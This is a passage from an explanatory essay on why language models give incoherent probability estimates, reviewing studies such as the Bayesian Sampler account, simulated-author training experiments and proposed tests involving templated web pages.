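Some of this incoherence follows a pattern also found in people. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, including these two:

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

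$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

Expressions like $Z_1$, which add as many probabilities as they subtract, were generally close to zero. Those like $Z_3$, which add one more than they subtract, were too high, and those that add two more were higher still. Larger models had smaller deviations.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It assumes that people imagine a few cases, count how many include the event, and blend the result with a prior expectation centered on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, *N* is the number of imagined cases and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

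$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

Suppose someone imagines eight cases and β is 1. If the underlying chance of rain is 30%, the chance of a windy day without rain is 20%, and the chance of rain or wind is 50%, the average answers will be 34%, 26% and 50%. $Z_3$ is then 10 percentage points instead of zero, while the shifts cancel out in $Z_1$.

However, anything that pulls answers toward 50% would produce the same pattern, including random percentages copied from web pages. In the mixture account of next-word prediction, a model might answer with a random number from 0 to 100 in 20% of cases. Those numbers average 50, so an underlying 30% again becomes 34% on average, and the averages for the other expressions also match the example above.

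Repeated answers can help to separate the two explanations. Under the Bayesian Sampler, the variance of the answers is

$$\frac{N\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

The standard deviation is largest at 50% and falls toward 0% and 100%, forming an upside-down U. In the example, it is 14 points for an event with an underlying probability of 50% and about 8 points for one at 90%. Mixing in random numbers has the opposite effect, because a random number is usually further from 90 than from 50. If the other answers never varied, the standard deviation would be 13 points at 50% and 21 points at 90%.

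Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times and found the upside-down U in all four models, as earlier studies had in people. This is some evidence that random percentages are not the main cause of these models' incoherence, though variation from other sources could hide the effect of those percentages. It provides little evidence about templates that repeat one number or follow a pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths' results also don't establish that models draw anything like mental samples. They acknowledge that a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples, fits the results as well, and their link between the Bayesian Sampler and next-word prediction is a conjecture. Neither a pull toward 50% nor a few random numbers would explain Gemini's answers about Taiwan. Either would shift the probabilities of an event and its opposite in ways that cancel on average, leaving the average total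 at 100%, but Gemini's answers total 123%.

### Consistent authors, incoherent models

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that training text is generally incoherent, so it is unclear why a model that learns from it should be coherent. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small experiment, which used 10,000 documents generated by three equally common kinds of simulated author. Two kinds held different sets of beliefs, and the third accepted both sets, including the contradictions.

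When a model trained on this corpus wrote documents, 31% fit the first set of beliefs, 33% fit the second, and 36% fit only the authors who accepted both. The model thus produced contradictory documents about as often as they occurred in the corpus. Even if the corpus had contained no such documents, the model would have contradicted itself from one document to the next, because the other two kinds of author disagreed. Contradictions between documents resemble inconsistent answers across separate chats, while those within a document resemble inconsistency in a single chat.

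Disagreement between coherent authors could explain Gemini's answers about Taiwan in the same way. Suppose one group of writers gives a blockade a 35% chance and no blockade 65%, while another group says 12% and 88%. If the question about a blockade sounds more like the first group's writing and the question about no blockade sounds more like the second's, a model might answer 35% and 88%, even though each group's probabilities add up to 100%.

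Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained 120 small models on artificial texts whose simulated authors were all consistent, each ranking items in a fixed order. Some models still broke one in five of the rules linking three statements about the order.

The researchers trace this to a voting paradox. If three writers rank three items as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model that matched every majority view would produce a circular ranking.

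Giving each of the three statements in this circle a probability of two-thirds is coherent, since those are the right probabilities if each author is equally likely to be correct. The circle therefore isn't a Dutch book. The study's test comes from fuzzy logic and is stricter than probability theory. An average of coherent forecasts is coherent as long as each author's weight stays the same across questions. When the weights change with the question, as in the Taiwan example, disagreement between authors can make the average incoherent.

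A follow-up provides better evidence. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 models on similar texts and tested rules of probability directly. The models gave opposite statements probabilities that added up to 100%, but did poorly on this rule:

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

Both sides are the probability that A and B are both true, so they should be equal. A model can therefore give incoherent probabilities even if every author in its training text is coherent. But the artificial language had only 200 names and two relations, so it is hard to say how much of the incoherence in large models arises this way.

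In both studies, models became more consistent after further training on texts they had written themselves. In one group from the 2022 study, the share of broken rules fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement, so model-written text can evidently reduce incoherence as well as add to it.

### Weighing the other explanations

Random variation between answers explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs on 95% of the questions, and averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only modestly. Randomness may matter more in the results from Filbry and colleagues, who used a setting that allowed answers to vary and counted even tiny gaps as incoherence.

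Sensitivity to wording clearly contributes to incoherent probabilities, since a comment about coffee can change a model's forecast. Training text could explain this sensitivity, for example if a cheerful remark makes the model continue as an optimistic writer would.

Models may also learn biases from ordinary human writing. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) tested three models on 61 reasoning and judgment problems, using a theory that predicts both people's correct answers and their mistakes. The models' answers fit the theory on 59% of the problems for GPT-3, 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4. Koralus suggests that models could learn human mistakes even from examples of good reasoning, because the same habits of thought produce both. If so, removing junk pages from the training data wouldn't help much. Ordinary usage is also slightly incoherent, as the antonym gap between "likely" and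 "unlikely" shows.

The resemblance to people has limits, however. Kamath and colleagues compared how eight reasoning models and people judged the likelihood of everyday conclusions, and none of the models reproduced the spread of human answers.

None of the studies of large models varied the training text. Andrews and Sarkar compared finished models that differ in size, training text and post-training, so the hundredfold difference in their losses can't be attributed to any one of these. Betz and Richardson did vary the text, by changing how much the texts' authors agreed and which of their views they expressed, but they never included an incoherent author. Incoherent web pages remain one of several possible causes of incoherent answers.

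### What would point to web text

Language models can make errors that reflect how often words and numbers appear in their training text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so difficulty can't explain the gap.

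If templated pages cause incoherence, models should be most incoherent on those pages' topics and phrasings. To test this, researchers could find real families of such pages in an open corpus and ask a model three pairs of questions, each about the probability of an event and its opposite. The first pair would copy a template, such as "Chance of snow in Ashby on 4 May". The second would ask about the same snow in ordinary words, and the third would ask about an equally uncertain event that no template covers. If templates are responsible, the sum of the two probabilities should be furthest from 100% for the first pair, and the model should favor the numbers that those pages use most.

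Bookmakers' odds could provide a more specific clue, because their built-in profit margin makes the implied probabilities total more than 100%. If a model's probabilities totaled about 105% for tennis matches but 100% for two-candidate elections, it would probably have learned this from odds pages, even though those pages contain no mistake.

Some of the existing data could be reanalyzed for such patterns. Automated forecasts are common on the web for weather and probably rarer for politics, so an easy first check would be to separate the weather and political results, which Zhu and Griffiths reported together. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts are less useful for this purpose, because a request with 60 standardized returns hardly resembles an ordinary web page and they tested no other subject.
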